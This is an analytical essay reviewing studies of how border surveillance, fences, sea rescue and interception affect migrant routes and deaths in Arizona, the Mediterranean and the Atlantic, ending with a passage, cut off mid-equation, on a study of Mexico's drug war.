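Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, tested whether surveillance equipment had itself pushed people onto harder ground. They studied one busy corridor of the Arizona border using a method that archaeologists and military scientists use to work out how people move across terrain. The software divides the land into a grid and estimates the energy a person burns walking across each square. Undark's *In the Sonoran Desert, GIS Helps to Map Migrant Deaths* (2021) reports that Chambers, a geographer, based the estimates on slope, terrain, average body weight and walking speed.

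The researchers next calculated a viewshed, which marks every square visible from a given point, such as the top of a tower. With both grids, they could compare the energy a walker spends in sight of the towers with the energy it takes to stay out of sight. They then compared the results with the places where people had recovered remains before and after the government added surveillance.

The 2023 paper by the same group gives the formula it used for level and rising ground:

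oxygen use = 0.2 × *v* + 0.9 × *v* × *g* + 3.5

Here *v* is walking speed in metres per minute, *g* is the gradient, and the result is in millilitres of oxygen per minute for each kilogram of body weight. At 60 metres a minute, a slow walk, flat ground takes 15.5 and a 10% slope takes 20.9, about a third more. If a detour over such a slope is also 30% longer than a direct path over flat ground, the walk takes about 75% more oxygen. Exercise physiologists use these coefficients for running. Their walking formula halves the first and doubles the second, which would make the same slope more than twice as hard as flat ground, so the model probably understates the extra effort of walking uphill. Most of the extra energy turns into body heat. Chambers estimates that a young man setting out from one point in a hot valley could walk seven or eight miles before his temperature became dangerous.

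The 2021 study found a significant correlation among the locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and the places where remains were found. Chambers and colleagues argue that migrants were taking longer and harder paths around towers and checkpoints well inside the country. They call this a third funnel effect because enforcement had already moved people from the big cities to Arizona, and then from Arizona's border towns into open desert.

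That is what we would expect if towers push people into worse terrain. But some of the correlation would appear even if the towers had no effect, because the Border Patrol has good reason to put towers where people already walk, and some people will die wherever many walk. Comparing remains found before and after the build-up deals with part of this problem, but it can't separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of anything else that changed over the same years. A correlation of this kind also doesn't show how many people would have lived without the towers.

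*Bodily Inertia and the Weaponization of the Sonoran Desert* (Boyce, Chambers and Launius, 2019) has better evidence in one respect, because it tracks the movements of living migrants. No More Deaths, a humanitarian group, leaves water for migrants in the desert and records how much is gone. The researchers used 4,847 of these log entries from 2012 to 2015, covering 27,439 gallons at 512 sites in one corridor. They identified which sites had become busier and which had fallen out of use, then scored the surrounding terrain on an index of ruggedness based on slope, jaggedness, vegetation and ground temperature. They found that use had shifted towards more rugged ground.

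The medical examiner and the Border Patrol had no part in producing those logs, so the result doesn't depend on who finds bodies or who makes arrests. But the volunteers chose where to put the water, and vandals damaged some of the sites. If vandals most often hit the sites that were easiest to reach, recorded use there could fall even if no migrants changed route. The logs also cover only four years and include no comparison corridor where enforcement stayed the same. They support the claim that routes were getting harder, but they don't show how much of that was due to towers.

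### Fences and a miscounted increase

*Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, examines the Secure Fence Act of 2006, which authorised hundreds of miles of fencing, as well as vehicle barriers, checkpoints, cameras and drones. The study maps 3,041 sets of remains found in Arizona and looks for hot spots, which are clusters so dense that they are unlikely to be due to chance. For each place, the test takes the number of deaths there and nearby, subtracts the number expected if deaths were spread evenly, and divides by the standard deviation. If deaths were spread at random, a result above about 2.6 would occur less than 1% of the time.

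After the law there were many more such clusters, and the main one had moved and become denser. The paper also reports a 50% increase in remains, from 1,215 to 1,826, and concludes that the fence led to more deaths. But the first period, 2000 to 2007, is eight years long and the second, 2008 to 2019, is twelve, though the paper describes them as equal. Both periods average about 152 remains a year, so the yearly number didn't rise. The longer second period could also account for some of the new hot spots, since a cluster is easier to tell from chance when there are more deaths.

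Arrest numbers support the paper's conclusion better. The Tucson sector made about 3.4 million arrests in fiscal 2000–2007 and 1.5 million in 2008–2019, and remains per 100,000 arrests rose from about 35 to 121. Fewer people seem to have been crossing, but about as many were dying each year.

The paper's other test is a danger index, which gives equal weight to an area's slope and its distance from roads, cities, tribal lands, rivers and desert. The index rates the area of the largest new cluster as relatively safe. The paper's explanation is that people had to cross more dangerous land to get there, and that the new fencing had made the walk longer. That may well be right, but the index isn't much of a test if clusters in safe areas and clusters in dangerous areas both count as support. The paper's point about vehicle barriers is more convincing. These barriers stop cars but let walkers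 through, so people who would once have driven across the desert could still cross it on foot, which is far more dangerous.

### Other explanations for the deaths

The yearly figures in Chambers and colleagues (2023) mostly rule out the most obvious rival explanation, that more people were crossing. The rates in the last column come from dividing one column by the other.

| Fiscal year | Arrests in the Tucson sector | Remains recovered | Remains per 100,000 arrests |
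|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 53,061 | 8 | 15 |
| 1999 | 470,449 | 19 | 4 |
| 2005 | 439,079 | 199 | 45 |
| 2010 | 212,202 | 221 | 104 |
| 2015 | 63,397 | 135 | 213 |
| 2017 | 38,657 | 134 | 347 |
| 2019 | 63,490 | 124 | 195 |
| 2020 | 66,076 | 206 | 312 |
| 2022 | 251,984 | 179 | 71 |

Between 2005 and 2017 arrests fell by 91% and remains by only a third. But arrests are a poor stand-in for crossings. If *m* is the risk of death on each attempt and *p* is the chance of arrest, then

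deaths per arrest = *m* / *p*

so the rate goes up when crossing becomes deadlier, and it also goes up when agents catch a smaller share of the people who cross. For the second explanation to account for the whole rise between 2005 and 2017, agents would have had to go from catching, say, half of all attempts to catching about one in fifteen, in years when the government was adding towers and checkpoints. That is hard to believe. A smaller decline in *p* is quite possible, though, particularly if people had moved to places where agents rarely go, so the true increase in danger was probably less than the rates suggest.

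Writers on the subject often cite the rise in the rate to 316 in 2020 (a revised count of remains explains the small difference from the table), but the last row of the table deserves more attention. Two years later the rate was down by more than three-quarters, in the same paper's figures, although the desert hadn't become safer. From March 2020 the government used a public-health rule, Title 42, to send most people straight back to Mexico, and many of them tried again. The share of people whom agents caught more than once within a year rose from 7% in 2019 to 27% in 2021. The count of encounters used to calculate the rate now included these expulsions, as well as asylum seekers who wanted agents to find them, and the larger count lowered the rate.

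Changes in who is crossing can affect the death rate as much as surveillance towers do. Repeated attempts also add to the danger, since each one leaves a person more exhausted. The number of remains found rose from 124 in 2019 to 206 in 2020, while the number of arrests hardly changed. Title 42 may partly explain the increase.

Summer temperatures in southern Arizona regularly pass 43°C, and officials and journalists often blame the heat for the deaths. Temperatures were also very high in the 1990s, when the medical examiner received about a dozen cases a year. Earlier work by the same researchers found that, over 30 years, remains tended to turn up in progressively cooler and shadier places, where it should be easier to keep body temperature down. The 2023 paper tried to separate the effect of heat from that of exertion, which it measured by oxygen use. For 2,744 sets of remains, it estimated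 how much the person's temperature would have risen on the walk from the border, then compared that rise with air temperature and with oxygen use. Oxygen use explained more than half of the variation in every period. Air temperature explained 39% in the 1990s and 68% in 2014–2019, when it was about level with oxygen use, and its share then dropped again.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the paper calculates the rise in body temperature from a formula that already contains air temperature and oxygen use. The regression therefore shows which input most affects the formula's result. It doesn't compare people who died with people who survived. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Campbell-Staton, Walker and colleagues modelled water loss and found that deaths clustered where the predicted loss was greatest. Walking hard and walking in heat both make people lose water, so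 the two papers' findings are compatible. Heat kills people on these routes, and does so more easily when the walk is longer, but it doesn't explain why so many more people were on long walks in 2005 than in 1995.

The rise in recovered remains could simply reflect better searching, since more volunteers and a Border Patrol rescue programme would lead to more finds even if the number of deaths stayed the same. According to the 2023 paper, the people who find bodies, such as ranchers, hikers and police, mostly keep to lower ground near roads. The paper argues that this bias stayed much the same throughout, but that is an assumption. Still, better searching would have to explain a tenfold rise in the medical examiner's cases between 1999 and 2005, and it could hardly explain why deaths from traffic accidents fell in the same years.

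The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is the rest of the enforcement, because walls, checkpoints and agents arrived in the same places as the towers at about the same time. Walls also kill people directly. A summary by the Binational Migration Institute (2024) reports 45 deaths from falls off the newly heightened barrier in southern California during fiscal years 2018–2023. Boyce and Chambers (2021), in *The corral apparatus*, modelled walls, checkpoints and towers together in two corridors and found a meaningful relationship with the pattern of deaths. They treat them as parts of one system, which is probably how a migrant experiences them. An official deciding whether to buy another tower therefore can't learn from the study what that tower would add.

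### Arrests fell where towers went up

The best evidence on towers alone comes from the RAND study that Washington Technology cited, which was funded by the Department of Homeland Security. *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Treyger, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) uses monthly arrests from 2008 to 2019 in the small zones into which the Border Patrol divides the border. Some zones received towers, at different times, and others did not, which allows a comparison.

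They made the comparison in two ways. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in arrests in zones that didn't get a tower from the change in zones that did, so that anything affecting both equally, such as a recession in Mexico, cancels out. A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of zones without towers, with the weights chosen so that its arrests matched those of the tower zones before the towers arrived. The estimated effect is the difference in arrests between the tower zones and this mixture afterward.

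The study relies on towers having two opposite effects on arrests. A tower helps agents catch people, which raises arrests, and leads people to avoid the area, which lowers them. A fall in arrests therefore suggests that avoidance was the larger effect. For example, if a tower raises the chance of arrest from 40% to 50% and arrests in the zone fall by 10%, the number of people crossing there must have fallen by 28%.

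Arrests fell in zones with integrated fixed towers, which carry radar and cameras and were installed in five groups of Arizona zones between August 2015 and December 2018. Treyger and colleagues call the evidence strong because the result held across both methods and different versions of each. They say the effect "was not trivial" but warn against relying on its exact size. Balloons carrying cameras seem to have raised arrests, and other camera towers may have too, though the evidence for those is weaker. Robbins, Treyger and Chang (2025) reached the same conclusion about the fixed towers in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluations of Border-Enforcement Measures*, a journal version of the work.

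Both papers describe migrants as deterred from crossing the watched areas, but a person who avoids a zone with a tower may have stayed in Mexico or may be walking through the next valley. Arrests in the tower's zone look the same in either case. The researchers also mention that the Border Patrol may have moved agents out of the zones with towers, in which case arrests would fall even if nobody changed route. Studies of fences suggest that migrants often change routes. *Border Walls and Death* cites one that found a 27% drop in crossings where pedestrian fencing went up, and another that found walls changed the routes but had little or no effect on the total number of crossings.

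Neither RAND paper measures deaths, and a rough check against the medical examiner's figures is inconclusive. In fiscal 2015, when the first of these towers arrived, the Tucson sector made 63,397 arrests and the medical examiner's office investigated 135 sets of remains. In 2019, after the last group was in place, there were 63,490 arrests and 124 sets of remains. But border-wide arrests more than doubled in 2019. If a larger share of the people in Arizona that year were also giving themselves up, fewer were walking through the desert to evade capture, and a similar number of remains would mean a greater risk for each of them. Data on deaths by zone and month, with and without towers, would settle the question. The RAND team already had similar data for arrests, but nobody seems to have made this comparison for deaths.

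There is quite good evidence that one type of tower redirects people, and very strong evidence that remote desert routes are deadlier. The number of deaths a given tower causes is unknown, and it could be close to zero where the alternative path is no more dangerous.

Most of the towers in these studies needed an operator at a screen, while the ones now going up use software to spot people. The digital-rights group EFF noted in July 2026 that the integrated fixed towers belong to the same programme as the autonomous ones. For a person on the ground, what matters is whether they are visible from the tower and whether agents will then come. Software doesn't change what is visible from a hilltop, so the viewshed method should still apply, with a larger radius for the new long-range models. The size of the effect may differ, though. A tower that watches without a break and sends fewer false alarms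 could give more people reason to take a detour, but it could also lead agents to more people in distress. The RAND results already differ between balloons and fixed towers, so it isn't safe to assume that a new kind of tower will have the same effect as an old one.

### Smugglers, rescues and fewer crossings

Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* reports that border officials blame smugglers rather than enforcement for the deaths and say agents need the technology to find and save people. John Mennell, a CBP spokesman in Arizona, told Undark that the desert is only one of many dangers and smugglers encourage migrants to ride on top of trains and shelter in packed houses.

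Smugglers often play a part in migrant deaths by abandoning people or leading them into danger, but enforcement can contribute too. As crossing became harder, migrants became much more likely to hire a smuggler. RAND's results also suggest that smugglers may be steering people around towers. Arrests of Central Americans fell more clearly than arrests of Mexicans, although many Central Americans were seeking asylum and had less reason to hide. One explanation RAND considers is that the smugglers had their own reasons to avoid being seen.

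The rescue argument for towers is stronger. In fiscal 2024 the Border Patrol responded to 3,302 rescue events and rescued 5,679 people, according to GAO. Anyone who proposes taking towers down should be able to say who would find those people. The figure is hard to use as evidence for towers, though. The Border Patrol defines a rescue as saving someone from a situation that could result in imminent death or bodily injury, so not every rescue is a life saved. The count also includes US citizens and others lawfully in the country. It excludes large groups who call 911 to surrender, except for members who need medical help.

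The total also isn't broken down by how agents learned of each person. Many rescues begin with a phone call. Rescue beacons, towers with a button that people in trouble can press, led to 70 rescues that year, or about 2% of the events. Cameras on surveillance towers may have found some of the others. But being within range doesn't guarantee help, since José Morales Bernal died in New Mexico within reach of three towers.

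A count of rescues has the same weakness as a count of arrests. It rises both when agents get better at finding people in danger and when more people are in danger. If towers lead a thousand people to take a harder route and agents rescue fifty of them, the count rises by fifty. An evaluation would have to estimate how many people would have needed rescuing without the towers.

The Border Patrol has not yet established whether its programmes reduce migrant deaths. In 2006 GAO found that the agency had credited two of them with reducing deaths between 2003 and 2004 without accounting for the weather or for changes in the number of people crossing. In July 2026 GAO was still waiting for an evaluation of the rescue programme that began in 2017. The Border Patrol expected to finish a first assessment by September, but that assessment checks whether staff follow procedures. A study of whether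 the programme achieves its aims would come later.

GAO also found that CBP's latest report to Congress left out the number of beacons in each sector, how often people in distress had used each one, and what problems they had, all of which the law requires. Officials said they had omitted the number of beacons by accident and hadn't known the rest was required. CBP had never reported how often people used the beacons. CBP also dropped the breakdown of rescues by type, such as heat or water, because the law didn't specifically require it.

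The officials' last argument is that if far fewer people cross, fewer will die, even if each crossing is more dangerous. The fall in crossings since 2025 should be a good test of this. The number of got-aways, who are mostly trying to hide and so are the most likely to take remote routes, fell by about 72% between 2024 and 2025. If the risk to each of them stayed the same, their deaths should have fallen by as much. A smaller drop would mean that crossing had become more dangerous.

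Official figures can't yet show which of these happened. CBP's August 2025 report covers fiscal 2024, the year before crossings fell, and its successor wasn't final when GAO completed its review in July 2026. Some of the remains found in 2025 and 2026 will belong to people who died in the busier years before, so dividing total remains by crossings will make the desert look deadlier than it was. The medical examiner's office grades the condition of each body, so researchers could avoid this problem by counting only recent deaths.

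Arizona's history suggests that deaths will have fallen, but by less than crossings. When arrests dropped by 42% between 2010 and 2011, the number of remains dropped by 21%. The gap was wider when crossings fell over a longer period. By 2017, the sector was making fewer arrests than in 1990, but the medical examiner was receiving almost 17 times as many remains.

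## Sea crossings to Europe

Spain began to watch its southern coast with radar while deaths in Arizona were still rising. The Strait of Gibraltar is about 14 km wide at its narrowest, and small boats carrying migrants or drugs could cross it unseen. The government approved a plan for closer surveillance there in 1999, according to the Migration Policy Institute, a Washington research organisation. The Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force with military status, runs the resulting system, SIVE (from the Spanish for "integrated external surveillance system"). It was first deployed in 2002, according to *Nuevos retos* (Toledo Sierra, 2023), a presentation by an officer of the force's SIVE office. The system combined radar towers, infrared and daylight cameras, launches and helicopters, which together could detect a boat 10 km away, according to *Spain*, a news item from the civil-liberties group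 Statewatch. The first phase covered the coast of Cádiz, on the Spanish side of the Strait.

Border Patrol agents who find a man in the desert can arrest him and send him back, but crews who find an overloaded boat off Cádiz usually have to bring the passengers ashore in Spain, which can return some of them later under agreements with other countries. Rescue was among SIVE's purposes from the start. Better radar could therefore help crews find more boats without reducing arrivals, unless smugglers stopped sending boats or someone intercepted them nearer Africa.

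### From the Strait to the Atlantic

In 2006 more than 30,000 people landed in the Canary Islands, Spanish territory in the Atlantic off southern Morocco. That was the peak of the early Canary route, according to *Context*, a background text on irregular sea migration to the islands. Thousands had sailed directly from Senegal, a voyage of well over 1,000 km. This fits displacement, because the long crossing was crowded four years after Spain began watching the short one.

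But the islands also had some surveillance, since the authorities had tested SIVE there in 2002. Many of the passengers also came from a country where income per head was about a fifteenth of Spain's, compared with a sixth in Morocco. A Senegalese man who would otherwise have travelled overland to Morocco and crossed the Strait counts as displaced, but one who left only because a direct boat had become available does not, and both look the same in arrival figures.

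Arrivals then fell sharply, and only 9,520 people landed in the islands from 2009 to 2019 (Bird, 2022). Surveillance had improved, but Spain had also begun joint patrols off the African coast, signed readmission agreements with West African governments and jailed boat captains. The patrols and agreements operated on the African side, far out of range of radar on the Spanish coast. The fall is good evidence that the whole package worked on that route, but we can't infer much from it about SIVE's own effect.

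Since then, the main routes have shifted back and forth. *Strait of Gibraltar Route*, a history by the Spanish migrants' rights group Caminando Fronteras, says people turned to the Strait and the nearby Alboran Sea in 2018, after the eastern and central Mediterranean routes closed. It reports that tighter control there pushed people towards Algeria and the Canaries the next year. Arrivals in the Canaries reached 40,330 in 2023 and 46,843 in 2024. Most people who came in 2024 landed on El Hierro, the westernmost island, according to The World's *Irregular migration to Europe is down — except on Spain's Canary Islands* (2025). This suggests that many boats now take a wide course through the open ocean.

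In *(Un)securing the border*, Alarm Phone, a network that campaigns for freedom of movement, calls the rise in crossings and deaths a direct consequence of militarised borders. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Canary Islands migrant smugglers ramp up to meet demand* agrees only in part, attributing some of the increase to Malians and other West Africans who gave up on the route north across the Sahara, many on their smugglers' advice. The reasons included tighter migration policy in Tunisia, abuses in Libya and renewed war in northern Mali. The war would have displaced people even if Europe had no border controls. Numbers on the central Mediterranean route, from Libya and Tunisia to Italy and Malta, fell by 59% between 2023 and 2024.

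### Measuring diversion between routes

Migration researchers usually call displacement between routes "diversion". Governments send ships where they expect boats, so a simple comparison would show more crossings wherever there was more enforcement and hide any deterrence. To measure diversion, researchers therefore have to separate the effect of enforcement on migration from the effect of migration on enforcement.

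Fasani, Frattini and Weisser (2019), in *Asylum Policies in Europe and the Refugee Crisis*, report a way around this. Fasani and Frattini used quarterly counts of people detected crossing the EU's external border from 2009 to 2015, by route and nationality. They matched these with the operations that Frontex, the EU's border agency, ran on each route, measured by number, days and budget. Enforcement increased on routes near countries that held the EU's rotating presidency or had an election coming. Presidencies and elections are scheduled in advance, whatever the migrants do. By using only the part of enforcement that followed this political calendar, Fasani and Frattini could estimate enforcement's effect on crossings.

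They found that doubling yearly enforcement effort would have cut illegal crossings on the same route by 15–30%. The effect was clear on land, but the estimate for sea crossings was too imprecise to distinguish deterrence from no effect. They could still rule out that more Frontex operations drew more people. People from countries at war responded less than others.

Fasani and colleagues looked for diversion after March 2016, when the EU and Turkey agreed to close the eastern Mediterranean route to Greece. Crossings on the central route rose substantially over the next six months, and they conclude that much of the effect of border enforcement could be diversion. Those months include the summer, when crossings rise every year, so the increase alone is weak evidence of diversion. Mesnard, Savatic and colleagues studied the same agreement using Frontex data and found that it blocked refugees,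 while other migrants moved to other routes.

Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama (2024), in *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea*, found that after the Libyan coastguard began intercepting boats in large numbers in 2017, attempted crossings on the central route fell and some people switched to the western route to Spain. The researchers think their estimate of diversion is too low because it leaves out people who moved to a different stretch of the Libyan or Tunisian coast.

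### Rescue ships and rubber boats

On 3 October 2013 a fishing boat from Libya sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing about 360 people. Two weeks later Italy launched Mare Nostrum, a naval rescue operation that patrolled up to 244 km from Italian shores, compared with 44 km for the previous EU operation. Some politicians objected that rescue would encourage more people to set out.

Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2022), in *Migrants at Sea*, take that objection seriously and try to measure it. In their model a migrant goes to sea when

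*α* × *σ* > *p*

where *α* is the value the person puts on reaching Europe, *σ* the chance of arriving and *p* the price. Investigators had found that sub-Saharan migrants paid about $700 for a place on an unsafe boat and $2,000–2,500 on a large, safer one. Take prices of $700 and $2,100, and suppose (these chances are invented) that rescue patrols raise the chance of arriving from 50% to 90% on a raft, and from 95% to 97% on a wooden boat. Before the patrols, a raft was worth taking for anyone who valued arrival at more than 700/0.5, or $1,400. With the patrols the threshold drops to about $780, so more people go.

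The patrols also change which boat people choose. The wooden boat costs $1,400 more than the raft. Before the patrols, it reduced the chance of failure by 45 percentage points, which was worth the extra money to anyone who valued arrival at more than about $3,100. With the patrols, it reduces the chance by only seven points, so the threshold rises to $20,000. Someone who switches to a raft as a result faces a 10% chance of failure, up from 5%, even though the patrols made both kinds of boat safer. Whether the average risk rises depends on how many people switch.

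Testing this directly is difficult, because rescue operations covered the whole sea at once and left no comparison area. Deiana and colleagues used the weather instead. Rafts cope badly with waves. If rescue had filled the sea with rafts that nobody would otherwise have launched, departures should have become more sensitive to rough water. They combined the Italian police's daily arrivals from May 2013 to October 2017 with recorded deaths, wave heights off Tripoli and the types of boat in use. In simplified form, their equation is

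expected crossings = exp[*h* × (*a* + *b*·*S* + *c*·*R* + *d*·*S*·*R*) + week effect]

Here *h* is wave height, *S* is 1 during intense rescue operations and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the share of unsafe boats that week. The week effect absorbs everything that changes slowly, such as a war or a season, so the estimate comes from comparing calm and rough days within a single week. The coefficient *d* came out strongly negative. During intense rescue, in a week when all the boats were unsafe, another 10 cm of wave height cut crossings by a further 34–48%, depending on which boats count as unsafe. (The paper gives 41–65%, reading the coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates effects this large.)

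Inflatable boats carried about 11% of the people crossing before Mare Nostrum and roughly 70% during Triton II, the EU operation that began in 2015. Deiana and colleagues conclude that almost all the additional crossings were on unsafe boats, that the voyage became riskier, and that total deaths probably rose as well. They insist that this is no argument for ending rescue, because many people could now afford a journey they badly wanted to make.

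The inference from waves to total departures relies on the model. Another EU operation started destroying smugglers' vessels in 2015, which made cheap, disposable rafts more attractive with or without rescue operations. If smugglers switched for that reason, departures would become more sensitive to waves even if no more people left. The model's estimate of danger is also hard to take literally. It puts the chance of success on a raft at less than a tenth of that on a sturdier boat, while recorded deaths on the route ran at about 2%. Deiana and colleagues answer that their figure is the risk before anyone adjusts their behaviour, so it need not match the recorded one. That may be so, but the direction of the effect is still more credible than its size.

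The study's most direct evidence comes from August 2017, when Italy's code of conduct for charities' rescue ships drove most of the ships out of Libyan waters. The share of people crossing on inflatables dropped from about 80% to 40%, and crossings fell sharply. But the EU had banned exports of inflatable boats to Libya that July, and Libyan interceptions were increasing. The study counts an attempt only when someone arrives or dies, so its figures leave out people the Libyan coastguard took back.

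### Did rescue bring more people to sea?

Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, reached the opposite conclusion about departures. They counted each month's attempted crossings as the sum of arrivals, people returned to Libya or Tunisia, and deaths. They then fitted a statistical model to how attempts had moved with conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates, weather, unemployment and air traffic before an intervention. They used the model to predict how many attempts there would have been afterwards without the intervention.

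During Mare Nostrum, attempted crossings stayed within the range the model predicted, apart from a small excess in the spring and summer of 2014 that was not statistically significant. They also stayed within that range for nearly two years after charities began running rescue ships in August 2014. Once Libya's coastguard took on a larger role in 2017, attempts fell below the prediction.

| Question | Deiana and colleagues | Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues |
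|---|---|---|
| Did rescue increase attempts? | Yes, almost entirely on unsafe boats | No discernible increase |
| Did smugglers switch to worse boats? | Yes | Not tested |
| Was the voyage deadlier during rescue? | Yes, in the most intense periods | Recorded death rate was lower than before or after |
| Did Libyan interceptions reduce attempts? | Not tested separately | Yes |

The studies contradict each other in the first and third rows but not on boats, because Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues say that rescue may have influenced smugglers' decisions and leave the matter to later research. Their monthly data were also too coarse to show a response that lasted a few days.

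Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues reasonably object that nobody has good data on what smugglers charge, what their costs are or how safe each kind of boat is, so a model of the market rests on guesses. But their own prediction, built from prices and conflicts, has a margin of error, so it could miss a modest effect from rescues.

Other evidence suggests that the effect on departures is not large. The Migration Policy Centre's *Sea Rescue NGOs* found no relationship between charity ships at sea and departures from Libya from 2014 to October 2019. Fasani and colleagues also report preliminary work by Fasani and Weisser, who divided the central Mediterranean into small hexagons and tracked each one monthly. Where Mare Nostrum was active, the chance of a deadly incident fell. Its effect on boats in distress faded after about eight months, roughly as long as extra police reduced robberies in the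 New York subway. The effect may have faded because smugglers adjusted to the patrols.

There is strong evidence that smugglers moved to cheaper and weaker boats, though rescue was probably only one of the reasons. The evidence that rescue led many more people to attempt the crossing is weak. If it didn't, rescue would have raised deaths only if the danger it added by encouraging weaker boats outweighed the protection it provided. The lower recorded death rate during rescue operations is evidence against that.

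### Who receives the alert

Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama describe how, since 2017, the EU has cut back its naval presence off Libya and sent aircraft to monitor the Libyan search-and-rescue zone. When an aircraft finds a boat, the EU can ask the Libyan coastguard, which it began training in October 2016, to reach the boat before it enters the zones where Italy or Malta is responsible. Member states are also improving their own detection. The SIVE office's 2023 presentation listed detection and early warning as its new challenges, and EuroMed Rights' *Digital technologies for migration control at the Spanish southern border* (2024) examines the detection of small boats in the Canaries as part of a study of automation at Spain's borders.

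The case for this surveillance resembles CBP's case for its towers: rescuers can't help a boat they haven't seen. The objection is that a sighting can lead to a rescue or a forced return, depending on who gets the call. International law requires rescuers to take people to a place of safety, and international ships generally may not return anyone to Libya, where migrants face detention, trafficking and violence. That rule doesn't stop the Libyan coastguard from returning them. It has abused and shot at migrants, according to reports that Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama cite, and often could not be reached in an emergency. Software that picks small boats out of radar or camera images would produce more and earlier sightings, but it would not affect who gets the call.

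Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama's model predicts that attempted crossings fall from about 14,600 a month to 3,400 when the share of boats that rescuers take to Europe falls from 90% to 50%. Smugglers also changed tactics. For rubber boats, the model predicts that once Libya intercepts nearly 60% of departures, smugglers will favour carrying 50 people or fewer over carrying more than 100, because small boats are better at slipping past the coast. Those boats then have to survive further out to sea, and people trying to avoid the Libyans may delay calling for help.

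Official results record little of this because Frontex counts a crossing when a member state's authorities detect someone entering or trying to enter illegally. Its figure therefore generally leaves out people stopped off Libya or Senegal by those countries' own forces, even after a month at sea, in detention and at sea again. Frontex recorded 239,000 irregular crossings in 2024 and 178,000 in 2025. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, points out that policymakers credit tougher controls for the fall, but that the end of the Assad regime in Syria in December 2024 was a major cause. It also cites interviews with 102 smugglers as a sign that demand for their services has grown on the main routes.

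### Deaths per attempt

The Missing Migrants Project, run by the UN's International Organization for Migration, is the standard record of deaths at sea. For the central Mediterranean, it lists 4,572 people dead or missing in 2016 and 1,286 in 2025, a fall of 72%. The project counts people as missing when witnesses say they were on a boat that sank. It may therefore miss the deaths when a boat drifts into the Atlantic and sinks with everyone on board, leaving no witnesses.

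*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many deaths the project missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. The simplest version compares two lists. Suppose coastguards report 100 shipwrecks and newspapers report 60, with 30 on both lists. The newspapers reported 30% of the coastguards' shipwrecks. If they reported 30% of all shipwrecks, the total is 60/0.3, or 200. The two lists together contain only 130, so 70 went unreported. When newspapers copy from coastguards, the overlap is inflated and the estimate is too low. Zens and Sigman used four kinds of source, allowed for copying and let the chance of a report depend on how many people died.

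The project recorded 25,712 deaths on the route from 2014 to 2025. The researchers estimate that the true total was between 31,922 and 41,413, so the records include about 62–81% of deaths. Most of the unrecorded deaths were probably in 2014–2016. Small incidents were the most likely to go unreported, which matters more now that the average recorded incident kills fewer than five people, down from almost 20 in 2014. The method infers missing shipwrecks from reported ones, so it provides little information about boats that had no chance of being noticed, which Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama fear have become more common.

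To find out how dangerous a route is, researchers divide deaths by attempts:

risk per attempt = *D* / (*A* + *P* + *D*)

where *A* is arrivals, *P* people intercepted and returned, and *D* deaths. By the figures Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama give for the central route since 2014, more than 17,000 people had died among about 690,000 attempts, or 2.5%. If the records held only 62–81% of deaths in those years too, the risk was 3–4%.

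On the Atlantic route the larger problem is *P*, the number of people who attempt the crossing. Bird notes that Moroccan, Mauritanian and Senegalese forces have intercepted an unknown but probably significant number of people. If they stopped 20,000 in 2024, on top of the 46,843 who arrived, the risk per attempt was about 30% lower than a calculation from arrivals alone would suggest, with the same number of deaths. Their patrols could make the crossing look safer without making it safer for the people they don't stop. Caminando Fronteras' *Canary Islands Route* counted 1,784 people dead or missing in 2022. Many observers call the route the deadliest into Europe, and they may well be right, but the ranking depends on how many people attempt the crossing, which nobody knows.

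One person can also make several attempts. If each attempt carries a 2% risk, someone whom the Libyans return twice and who then sails a third time runs a total risk of nearly 6%. An interception policy can therefore raise the risk for each person determined to go without changing the risk per attempt.

Raw deaths and deaths per attempt can also move in opposite directions, and an evaluation needs both. If interceptions cut attempts from 14,600 to 3,400 a month, as Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama estimate, each remaining attempt would have to become more than four times as deadly for total deaths to stay level. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues found a higher death rate once the returns began, but a rise that large is unlikely. Interception has probably reduced the number of people who drown between Libya and Italy. Some of the people who no longer made that crossing went to Spain by sea instead.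 Others went back to Libyan detention centres, and the Missing Migrants Project does not count deaths in detention.

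## Drug routes in Mexico

Researchers who study sea crossings have mostly identified route changes after they happened. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) instead used a map of Mexico's roads to predict which towns would receive drug traffic when the government cracked down elsewhere, then checked whether it had arrived.

Felipe Calderón became president in December 2006 and sent 6,500 federal troops against traffickers in his second week. By the end of his term in 2012, about 45,000 troops were involved, and more than 50,000 people had died in drug-related violence. Critics argue that such campaigns mostly move the trade around. Coca growing, for example, seems to have shifted from Bolivia and Peru to Colombia after eradication in the 1990s, and back again after eradication in Colombia, with the total unchanged. But we can't tell from that pattern what growers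 would have done without eradication.

### Close elections as a natural experiment

Governments crack down where they see or expect violence, just as they send ships where they expect boats, so simply comparing places with and without crackdowns would mislead here too. Dell avoided this problem by looking at mayors. A Mexican mayor appoints the municipal police chief, and local police know who passes through town. Mayors from Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) were more likely than others to ask for federal forces, and had career reasons to cooperate with them.

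A town that the PAN won by 30 points probably differs in many ways from one that it lost by 30. Where a few votes decided the result, chance did much of the choosing. Dell therefore compared 70 municipalities that the PAN won by five points or less in 2007–2008 with 82 that it lost by the same margin. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 25 characteristics, including income, population and distance from the United States, and their homicide rates had been similar for 17 years. In its simplest form, her equation is

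killings per 100,000 = *a* + *b*·*W* + *c*·*W*·*M* + *d*·(1 − *W*)·*M*

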